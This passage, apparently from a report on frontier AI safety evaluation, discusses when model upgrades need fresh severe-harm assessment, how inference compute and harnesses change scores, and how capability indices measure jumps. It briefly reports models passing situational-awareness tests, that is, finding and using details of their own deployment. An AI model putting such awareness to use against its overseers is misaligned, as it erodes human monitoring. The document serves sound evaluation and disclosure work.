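The model had still improved in areas that matter for safety. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks scored relative to human performance, it averaged 1.27, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness, a model's ability to discover and use details of its own deployment. No other model had solved those three consistently.

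The biological and chemical result is harder to interpret. Google DeepMind placed the new model below an alert threshold that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached six months earlier, even though the new model was stronger on general benchmarks. Google had reworded the capability threshold in the meantime, and the card does not state whether the new wording accounts for the difference.

There is a reasonable case for Google's position. An olympiad medal does not show that a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, and Google's two conditions are meant to separate those kinds of progress. Google had also tested Gemini 3 Pro in the earlier Deep Think mode and found results consistent with the standard mode. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that anyone willing to build a scaffold and pay for more inference could already go well beyond Deep Think. The full evaluation later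 matched Google's expectation, and in cybersecurity Deep Think did worse than the standard mode once Google accounted for its cost.

Mowshowitz responded to the argument about scaffolds that if users could already build one as good as Google's, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with such a scaffold when it first released the model. If Google's scaffold was appreciably better, he argued, it needed its own tests.

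He added that much of the cost of using large amounts of inference is working out how to do it. A product that lets someone run $1,000 of inference on a query with no other expense removes that work, and so gives a malicious user more capability in practice. This matters most for attackers who have money but little engineering skill, since a well-staffed team could build its own scaffold.

Mowshowitz made these arguments when he believed that only the scaffold had changed. Google's case is weaker still because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that model scored 77.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think, more than double Gemini 3 Pro's score. Deep Think added only about 7.5 points, so most of the gain came from a new model version that the 12 February announcement did not mention. Google's earlier tests of Deep Think used the older weights,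 so they could not show that the new ones were safe.

Under Google's current wording, which it published two months after the dispute, the upgrade clearly met the first condition. It probably met the second for cybersecurity, because Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold there. A large general improvement soon after an alert is a good reason to test again. In the February card, Google DeepMind also describes a simpler trigger, with no second condition. It says it evaluates models at regular intervals and "when a significant capability jump is detected".

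Google may well have done enough testing before 12 February. The card dates the results only to "February, 2026", so readers cannot tell whether the full evaluation finished before subscribers got access. Google failed more clearly on disclosure. A short notice on release day could have named the underlying model, listed the tests Google had run and given a date for the results. That would also have answered most of Calvin's complaint, because it would have opened Google's reasoning to the same scrutiny as its competitors'.

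### Pro settings

OpenAI sells some models with a "Pro" setting, which raises the same issue even though the weights don't change. Mowshowitz explains in *GPT 5.5* that GPT-5.5 Pro uses the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with far more compute, and that OpenAI tests Pro separately only where it thinks the difference matters. He finds this acceptable in most cases.

The practice is easier to defend for some tests than for others. How long a model thinks may have little effect on whether it shows bias towards male or female usernames, but a large effect on how well it can troubleshoot a laboratory protocol. For severe-harm tests, OpenAI's own framework calls for "the highest-capability tier of system settings", which would normally mean Pro. If OpenAI leaves Pro out of one of those tests, it should explain why in the model card.

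Mowshowitz also objects to a missing baseline. For many of its severe-harm results, OpenAI compares GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, but not GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro often does much better than the other two, and without the old Pro's score, readers cannot tell how much of that comes from the new model. Suppose the old standard setting scores 40, the new one 50 and the new Pro 65. If the old Pro scored 62, the best available setting has improved by only 3 points, but if it scored 48, the improvement is 17. The published comparison would look the same in both cases, even though they call for different decisions about reassessment.

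### Specialised versions

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a version of GPT-5.5 with further training in the life sciences. OpenAI offers it to approved research organisations and government partners. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports detailed results only for biology and chemistry. It omits general results from other fields because OpenAI considers the model comparable to GPT-5.5 there.

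The card uses a different kind of evidence for each of three risks. For biological and chemical risk, OpenAI ran six evaluations, and Rosalind matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all but one, a test of virology troubleshooting. OpenAI treated Rosalind as High in the biological and chemical domain, as it had GPT-5.5. For cybersecurity, OpenAI says it found Rosalind at or below GPT-5.5's level but gives no scores. For AI self-improvement, it relied on GPT-5.5's assessment because the extra training data was unrelated to that subject.

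The argument about self-improvement is the weakest of the three, because skills can carry over between fields. OpenAI tested Rosalind on long genomics projects where it had to plan an analysis, check the data, build models and correct mistakes. AI research requires many of the same skills. The carry-over may well be small, but a few automated tests would have measured it, and OpenAI could have published the scores in a short table.

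A developer can also retest the right domain but miss the ability that changed. OpenAI designed Rosalind to help with research tasks, including literature retrieval. Its six biological and chemical evaluations cover troubleshooting, specialist knowledge and the design or selection of proteins and DNA, but none directly tests research synthesis.

The safeguards changed more than the measured abilities did. OpenAI trained Rosalind not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though the model still refuses malicious requests that would help someone make a weapon. OpenAI also did not use automated monitors to block unsafe answers in real time, relying mainly on vetting customers, along with later monitoring and contractual security requirements. Under these conditions, even a version with exactly GPT-5.5's abilities would have needed a fresh review of its safeguards, which a check only for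 new capability would miss.

### A short decision procedure

A developer can combine the better parts of these rules into five steps:

1. Record what has changed since the last fully assessed version, including the weights, compute limits, tools, refusals and groups of users.
2. For each kind of severe harm, write down why the earlier version was acceptable. The reason may be that it lacked the ability, or that safeguards would stop misuse.
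3. Run the automated severe-harm tests on the strongest configuration users will get, and set the scores that would trigger a full assessment beforehand. Include a test of the ability that the upgrade is meant to improve.
4. Carry out a full assessment for each kind of harm where a score reaches its trigger, or where a material improvement follows an earlier alert. If the upgrade removes a safeguard that the earlier argument relied on, review the safeguards as well.
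5. On release day, publish the comparison version, the changes, the test results and the reason for doing or skipping a full assessment.

The procedure can fail by missing a dangerous jump or by sending a harmless upgrade through a full assessment. A rough calculation helps to set the balance. Let *p* be the chance that the upgrade has become dangerous, *d* the chance that a full assessment would discover this in time, *L* the loss it would prevent and *C* the cost of the assessment. The assessment is worthwhile when

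*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

If *C* is $2 million, *L* is $1 billion and *d* is one half, the developer should run the assessment whenever *p* is above 0.4 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate *p* that precisely, but the example shows why a modest suspicion can justify an expensive test when the possible loss is large.

Unnecessary assessments take experts away from more dangerous models and can delay updates that fix safety problems. Considering each kind of harm separately limits this waste, because a model that improves at virology may not need new cybersecurity tests.

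Needless assessments are also easier to notice than missed jumps. The developer sees the bill and an unchanged result, while a missed jump may stay hidden until someone misuses the model. A company that learns only from the errors it can see will therefore tend to make its check too lenient. One remedy is to occasionally run a full assessment on an upgrade that the check has cleared. OpenAI's framework similarly calls for periodic deeper tests to validate the automated ones.

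## Choosing the configuration and the compute to test

A developer assessing a model has to choose its configuration and compute, because the same weights can fail a task with poor tools and a small token limit but solve it with better tools and a larger limit. A severe-harm test should show what a determined user could get out of the model, so testers adjust the prompts, tools, training and compute until they have brought out its best performance. If they do too little of this work, called elicitation, the developer will underestimate the danger.

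### What to fix before the test

Testers first choose a checkpoint, a version of the weights saved at one point in training. Two checkpoints of the same model can differ in important ways. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, received two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer one was the first model to solve both of AISI's cyber ranges from start to finish. A cyber range is a simulated network that the model has to attack.

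Evaluators must also decide whether to test a version that refuses dangerous requests. If such a model scores zero on a weapons test, the score shows only that the refusals worked on those prompts, not what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals or stole the weights. Evaluators therefore need to test ability on a version without refusal training and safeguards on the version that users will get.

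Next, the testers choose the tools and the scaffold, including whether the model can run code, search the web or keep notes during a long task. Finally, they limit the tokens the model may use in one attempt, the number of attempts, and the money it may spend on a task.

Results can depend on how the compute is divided as well as on the total, since ten million tokens can go to one long attempt or ten short ones. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, compared the two on five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget into ten attempts raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer from 42 to 61 per cent. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it raised the share only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent, and three of the newest models did worse with the split budget. Starting afresh helps more on exam questions than on long problems, where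 a model can benefit from building on its earlier work.

### Many attempts at the same task

The number of attempts matters because the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the formula given earlier, where *p* is the model's chance of success on each attempt. If *p* is 5 per cent, ten attempts give a 40 per cent chance of at least one success and fifty give about 92 per cent. A tester who makes only five attempts will see no success 77 per cent of the time. The model card could then report a failure on a task that a patient user would probably solve.

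The same assumptions give the expected cost of a success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by *p*. If an attempt costs $10, a person who keeps trying until one works will spend $200 on average. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, includes this "cost-of-pass" in a review of ways to express what a model can do.

The formula exaggerates the benefit of repetition when attempts fail for the same reason. Suppose the 5 per cent is an average because the model solves half the tasks 10 per cent of the time and never solves the other half, for which it lacks some necessary idea. With fifty attempts at each task, it will solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, which is about 50 per cent of the tasks rather than the 92 per cent the formula predicts from the average. Testers should therefore apply the formula to each task separately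 and then average the results.

Repetition also helps less if the user can't tell which attempt worked. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and, in only some of the runs, told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the solve rate by 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 without it. Even the 9-point gain overstates the benefit, because they counted a question as solved if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

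A user who can't judge the answers could ask another model to choose the best one. A small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues suggests that this recovers much of the lost performance on some benchmarks. But METR quotes earlier research in which common selection methods, such as majority voting, stopped improving after several hundred samples when no automatic check was available. Repeated attempts are therefore a bigger concern in cybersecurity than in laboratory work.

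### Noam Brown's proposal

During the dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, Noam Brown of OpenAI argued that the critics were missing the main problem. He wrote that most safety frameworks date from about 2023, before spending more on inference could make models much more capable. By 2026, GPT-5.2 performed very differently on the hardest tests at its low and extra-high settings. Brown wanted developers to report capability as a function of inference spending, for example by estimating how well a model would do with $1,000 per task and a very good scaffold.

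Brown thought that under such a rule, Deep Think would probably not have changed the conclusions about safety much, because the assessment of Gemini 3 Pro would already have covered heavy use of inference. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Brown repeated the argument and called for safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use.

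Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that a ready-made product saves an attacker the work of building a scaffold. He also replied that current safety arguments rest largely on several imperfect barriers and on dangerous methods being hard to find. If so, a product that makes an obscure method easy to use removes one of those barriers.

The practical objection is cost, since five attempts at each of a hundred tasks would cost up to $500,000 at $1,000 an attempt, for one model in one configuration. In cybersecurity, however, testers can learn a lot for much less. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 report on work with the security company Irregular, puts the average cost of an attempt with a 50-million-token limit at about $10, and the highest at under $60.

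Whether a fixed budget is generous also depends on the task, since $1,000 is a lot for work that would take an expert an hour but little for work that would take a month. Token prices change, so a result "at $1,000" soon goes out of date unless the card also gives the number of tokens. These are good reasons to refine the proposal, but none justifies going back to a single score at a small budget.

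### How far larger budgets raise results

AISI's recent measurements support Brown's main point, though the gains vary greatly between subjects. McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget on five benchmarks above the usual published level and averaged the gain over six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, and raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam. The gains on two software benchmarks and on HealthBench were between 0.3 and 1.3 points.

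The small software gains are easy to misread because developers already run those tests with large token budgets. On TerminalBench, for example, the budget rose only from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25 per cent. Readers therefore need to know the starting budget to interpret a claim that extra compute "adds little".

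Raising the token limit has a large effect on cybersecurity results. In the March study, models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI also estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. For the most capable models, this rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made progress over the past year look about 60 per cent faster, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

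Longer tasks need more compute. In cybersecurity and software, AISI found that agents use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. One of its cyber ranges, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a developer's threat scenario involves a week of skilled work, a test that stops at 2 million tokens can hardly rule it out.

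Most of this evidence comes from one institute, whose reports share some data. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. AISI also used fairly simple methods for spending extra compute, so a flat result may reflect the method rather than the model. Still, the cyber gains also appeared in Irregular's separate tests, and they are too large for a developer to ignore.

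### Reading a score against its cost

A score-against-cost curve shows how performance changes as spending rises. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so equal steps multiply the budget by the same factor. METR describes several ways to summarise the curve, including the score at a fixed budget, the cost of reaching a fixed score, and the score where the curve levels off. For a safety assessment, the right-hand end matters most, because if the score is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

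McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at that end by comparing the score *y* at the largest budget with the score at half of it:

slope = (*y*(largest) − *y*(half)) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. If the last doubling raises a score from 25 to 30 per cent, the slope is 5 ÷ 0.301, or about 17 points. They treat a slope below 1 point as weak growth. By that standard, all ten models they examined on AISI's shorter cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

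If a model's score stops rising as compute increases, the model may have reached its limit, or the test may have stopped it from using the extra compute, for example by capping the number of steps or deleting old messages. Testers can often tell which by reading the failed attempts. A model that repeatedly submits the same wrong answer has probably reached its limit, while one that was still making progress when its tokens ran out needs a bigger token budget.

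A tester can draw the curve by reading several points off one long run or by doing separate runs with different limits. METR warns that the two methods may give different results if the model is told its limit, because it will plan differently for a day's work than for a week's.

AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the token budget. In its example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. A straight line would predict 35 per cent at 100 million tokens and 53 per cent at a billion, but these predictions go beyond the data.

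The prediction for 100 million is reasonable, but the one for a billion is little more than a guess. Scores can't rise above 100 per cent, and many curves flatten well before that. Slopes also differ between models, so a developer can't reuse the slope from its previous release. On a long task such as The Last Ones, runs with little compute would have produced no complete successes to extrapolate from. AISI lists predicting high-compute results from lower-compute runs as an open problem.

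It is therefore safer to use extrapolation to justify more testing than to justify release. If the extrapolated line crosses an alert threshold at a budget that an attacker could afford, the developer should run the test at that budget. If the line stays below the threshold, the developer still doesn't know how the model would perform at that budget.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that a model must work out without instructions. It shows how much the harness, the software that connects the model to the games, can affect a score, though it doesn't test for severe harm. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider's harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories.

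| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the provider's harness than with maximum effort in the standard one. Maximum effort was the cheapest setting in each harness. ARC Prize observed that once a model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. A model that hasn't understood the game can waste a lot of money on moves, so a higher effort setting does not always cost more.

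OpenAI had already found the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the harness used at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and eventually dropped its oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra confirm that these settings matter.

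Many people then compared results from different harnesses. OpenAI reported a score of 99.9 per cent for Astra at launch, and that figure spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which is still an enormous improvement over Sol's 7.8.

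ARC Prize now publishes both results because the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the provider's harness is closer to how people use the model in OpenAI's products. The result from the provider's harness matters most for a severe-harm assessment, since an attacker has no reason to choose the weaker harness. The developer should also repeat the test in the old harness if it wants to compare the model with its predecessor.

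### GPT-6 Astra on open Erdős problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tests models on 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had settled as of August 2026. Its strict protocol gives each model one attempt at each conjecture, and the attempt ends once it has cost $300 or run for 72 hours, whichever comes first. The model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of Astra settled two conjectures, and four other models settled none.

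Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets or a different agent setup. Across all attempts, it settled five conjectures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total cost at over $220,000, or roughly $44,000 per conjecture settled. The benchmark run, which had a fixed budget, cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each of the two conjectures Astra settled. Both totals are correct, but they reflect different amounts of effort, and Epoch AI rightly counts only the two towards the benchmark score.

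These attempts also show how badly the formula for repeated attempts can mislead. Astra succeeded in all ten attempts across two conjectures and in four of ten across three others, but failed in all 172 attempts across 56 more. Overall, it succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or about 7 per cent. If every conjecture had offered the same 7 per cent chance, 192 attempts should have settled about 13 of them, not five. The comparison is rough because the attempts differed in their settings, but most of the failures clearly came from problems that were too hard for Astra at these budgets rather than from bad luck.

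Even a carefully designed budget can be metered at the wrong prices. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testers used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had really cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and excluded a third conjecture, which Astra had disproved for $405. They couldn't fully correct the error, though, because the model could see its metered budget. When it had really spent $300, the display showed only about $160, so Astra may have paced its work differently.

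The requirement for a Lean proof also lowers the score. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in the year, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Under this protocol, a model could have the right mathematical idea and still run out of money before finishing the Lean proof.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had settled 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. These solutions show how quickly the claim "no model can solve this" can become false when it rests on tests of five models with a fixed budget, though they don't show what Astra could have done with more money.

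### Deep Think and the well-funded attacker

Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro card reports that Deep Think did considerably worse than the standard mode on cyber tests, "accounting for inference costs". It adds that Deep Think showed no sign of higher capability "even at high levels of inference". The card gives no scores or inference budgets for either claim.

The difference between these claims matters because different attackers would choose different modes. Suppose the standard mode succeeds at 40 per cent of a set of attacks at $10 per attempt, and a slower mode succeeds at 50 per cent at $200 per attempt. Each success then costs $25 on average in the standard mode and $400 in the slower one. A criminal who sends out thousands of cheap attacks would choose the standard mode. But a well-funded group that wants to break into one power company would pay the higher price for an attack that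 the standard mode could not produce.

Dividing by cost therefore suits the first attacker but can hide the danger posed by the second. It is better to compare both modes at the same large budget. In the example, $200 would pay for twenty attempts in the standard mode. If those solved 60 per cent of the attacks, including every attack the slower mode could solve, the slower mode would add nothing for either attacker.

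Only Google DeepMind's second claim addresses a well-funded attacker, and it may well be right. Google has said that an earlier version of Deep Think worked on several ideas in parallel. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts help least on tasks where a model has to work through a changing computer environment step by step, which is what most hacking requires. A mode that does very well on olympiad problems could easily be a poor choice for hacking, so testers shouldn't assume that the most expensive setting is the strongest.

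Without numbers, a reader can't tell whether "high levels of inference" meant $50 a task or $5,000, or whether the standard mode was still improving when the tests stopped. The second question matters because Gemini 3.1 Pro had already reached the cyber alert threshold. AISI's attempts at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so even the "well-funded" attacker may not need much money. A table of scores at three or four budgets would have answered most of these questions.

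### The settings a card should state

Developers have begun to give elicitation more space. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on elicitation and separate sections on elicitation for cybersecurity and manipulation. Any model card can give the essential information in a short table for each important test. The table below uses the invented lock-analysis exercises, for which the alert threshold was six correct out of ten.

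| Setting | Example of an entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Checkpoint of 3 March; the public version is from 20 March |
| Refusal training | Left out for this test |
| Tools | Code execution and lock manuals; no internet |
| Scaffold | The developer's own agent software, which keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long histories |
| Tokens per attempt | 2, 10 and 50 million, counting input, reasoning and output |
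| Attempts and scoring | Ten per exercise; solved if any attempt succeeds, with the success rate per attempt also listed |
| Feedback | The software tells the model when a lock opens |
| Cost per attempt | $12 on average and $60 at most, at March prices |
| Attempts cut short | 30 per cent of failures at the largest budget ran out of tokens |
| Results | 4, 6 and 7 exercises solved at the three budgets |

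If the developer had tested only at 2 million tokens, it would have reported four exercises and no alert. The full entry shows that the model reached the threshold at 10 million tokens and was still improving at 50 million, so seven exercises is a lower bound. It also shows that the public version is 17 days newer than the one tested, and the developer should explain what changed.

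## Measuring the size of the jump

Once a developer has fixed the configuration, it can compare the new model with earlier ones by looking at gains on individual benchmarks, combining many benchmarks into one index, or estimating the length of task the model can complete. These methods can give very different impressions of the same model. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 per cent in September, but Astra was only about three weeks ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's combined index.

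### Gains on a single benchmark

Readers can tell which skill improved from the tasks in a single benchmark, but not from a few extra points on a general scale. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, who called Astra's performance "a meaningful step change". He was referring to how well the model solved unfamiliar environments and how efficiently it learned to do so.

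A percentage point on a benchmark does not represent a fixed amount of improvement. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles. When a model's general ability rises from 140 to 150 on Epoch AI's scale, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML but from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. A developer could therefore make the same improvement look modest or dramatic by choosing which result to put first.

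A score can also leave out a gain in speed. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives results for OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. Astra scored only modestly higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (72.6 per cent against 65.7), but the time per task fell from 75 minutes to 40. Astra would therefore successfully complete about 1.1 tasks an hour, roughly double Sol's 0.5. That rate could matter more than the score to someone using a model to attack many targets.

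Both scores must also come from the same test setup, so Astra's 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, measured with the provider's harness, can't be compared with the 0.5 per cent.

### When a benchmark saturates

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that further progress barely raises their scores. On Epoch AI's curve for ARC-AGI, raising a model's general ability from 140 to 145 adds about 23 percentage points to its expected score. Raising it from 160 to 165 adds only about 3 points, because the model already solves nearly everything.

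The highest achievable score on a benchmark may also be below 100 per cent. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and notes that some of the tasks have no solution. Until somebody works out how many, readers can't tell how much further scores can rise.

Saturation is especially problematic for tests that developers use to rule out a danger. If a model fails a task that any dangerous model would have to pass, the failure is good evidence that it isn't dangerous yet. A pass is much weaker evidence of danger, because the task may be far easier than causing the harm. Once every new model passes, the test provides no reassurance and can't show how much ability has increased.

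Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the top human performance thresholds on every task in a set of AI research tasks that Anthropic had used for several models. Anthropic acknowledged that the set no longer provided evidence that the model was below the level of concern. The company stopped reporting tasks with a maximum score and kept those with no upper limit, such as making a piece of code run as fast as possible. On that task, Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up, compared with 190-fold for Claude Opus 4.6.

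Open-ended scores avoid the ceiling, but they still depend on the setup. The older Opus 4.6 scored 427× with an experimental scaffold, which was higher than Mythos Preview's score with the standard one.

A developer can also replace a saturated test with a harder or newer one. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, the possibility that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a Google browser engine. On this set, Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer output tokens. The new set made it possible to compare the models again, though 20 flaws in one piece of software are a narrow sample.

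### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on a single scale even when they were tested on different benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index uses 41 benchmarks. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) and borrows from item response theory, a way of comparing students who sat different exams. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

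The method works because different models have taken some of the same benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 90 per cent on an easy benchmark and 40 per cent on a hard one, and model B has taken only the hard one and scored 60 per cent. B is probably more capable, and would probably score above 90 per cent on the easy benchmark. With hundreds of such overlaps, the method can estimate every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together.

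Epoch AI uses this formula for the score it expects model *m* to get on benchmark *b*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI score, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model should score 50 per cent. The slope *α* determines how quickly the score changes around that point. It is about 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, which is why the same improvement looked so different on the two tests.

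The formula would work equally well if every capability and difficulty score rose by ten points, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores are set by definition and have no uncertainty. Every other model's 90 per cent interval describes its position relative to them.

Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's benchmark scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent. This is sensible, because scores near 0 or 100 per cent are poor measures of ability. But saturation then affects the index as well as individual tests, because a very capable model may have many scores but few low enough to help place it on the index.

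The size of a point depends partly on the statistical model behind the index. The essay *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. A straight line on the ECI might therefore be a curve on another reasonable scale. This is a reason to be careful with words such as "acceleration", but two models can still be compared fairly within the same edition of the index.

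Scores can also change from one edition to the next. Epoch AI has put the reasoning model o1 at 142.3 in one table and 142.7 in another. Artificial Analysis, which publishes a separate index, listed GPT-6 Astra at 53 in September 2026 and later at 57, probably because the index or the test setup had changed rather than the model. A developer should take the old and new models' scores from the same edition and give its date.

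### Comparing a model with the trend

To judge whether a rise in the index is a jump, a developer can compare the new model with the score that the trend predicts for its release date:

expected score = last frontier score + trend slope × time elapsed

lead in time = (observed score − expected score) / trend slope

The earlier frontier model used to assess GPT-6 Astra is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about 1.07 years before Astra. GPT-5 scored 150, so at 15 points a year the expected score for Astra is 150 + 15 × 1.07, or about 166.1. Astra scored 167, about 0.9 points higher, which puts it 0.9 / 15 of a year, or about three weeks, ahead of the trend.

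OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, in September 2024, and it scored 135.9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 130.0 twelve weeks earlier, when the frontier was rising by roughly 8 points a year. At that rate, the expected score was about 131.8, so o1-preview was about six months ahead of the trend. At the later rate of 15 points a year, the expected score would have been about 133.5 and the lead only two months.

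| Model | Earlier frontier model | Time elapsed | Slope per year | Expected score | Observed score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5 (150) | 1.07 years | 15 | 166.1 | 167 | 3 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5 (150) | 1.07 years | 14 | 165.0 | 167 | 7 weeks |
| o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) | 0.23 years | 8 | 131.8 | 135.9 | 6 months |
| o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) | 0.23 years | 15 | 133.5 | 135.9 | 2 months |

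These leads are calculated from Epoch AI's scores and slopes, but Epoch AI doesn't publish the leads. The slope of 14 is its more recent estimate of how many points a year the frontier has advanced since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason.

How large a jump o1-preview made depends heavily on the baseline. By the evidence available at its release in September 2024, the model was well ahead of trend. In hindsight, it looks more like the start of a faster trend, whose slope nobody could have known then because o1-preview and o1-mini were its first models. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to use the slope known at the time, and should expect later models to change the assessment.

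The result also depends on the choice of starting model. GPT-5 was 13 months old when Astra came out, so the calculation doesn't show whether the 17-point gain came steadily or mostly in the last two months. A developer can check this by repeating the calculation from the most recent frontier model, although over a short period a small error in either score greatly changes the lead.

The uncertainty in the index is often larger than the lead. Epoch AI gives o1-mini a score of 136.6, with a 90 per cent interval from 133.0 to 138.0. On the old slope, that interval corresponds to a lead of about seven weeks to nine months. On the slope of 15 points a year, it runs from about two weeks behind the trend to nearly four months ahead. So the early reasoning models were probably a jump by the standards of their time, but its size is very uncertain.

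For Astra, rounding the score to a whole number could shift the lead by about 12 days either way. Epoch AI's intervals for o1 and o3 extend roughly 1.5 points on each side. If Astra's interval is similar, the lead could shift by another five weeks. The index is not precise enough to support "three weeks ahead", so "on trend" is a fair description of Astra's general capability.

### Anthropic's slope test

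Anthropic began publishing a trend analysis in April 2026, in section 2.3.6 of its card for Claude Mythos Preview. It built the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's index, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few tests and models link the internal results to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

Anthropic uses the highest-scoring setting for each of its models and keeps only the models that set a new high for the company. It then fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means scores are rising twice as fast as before.

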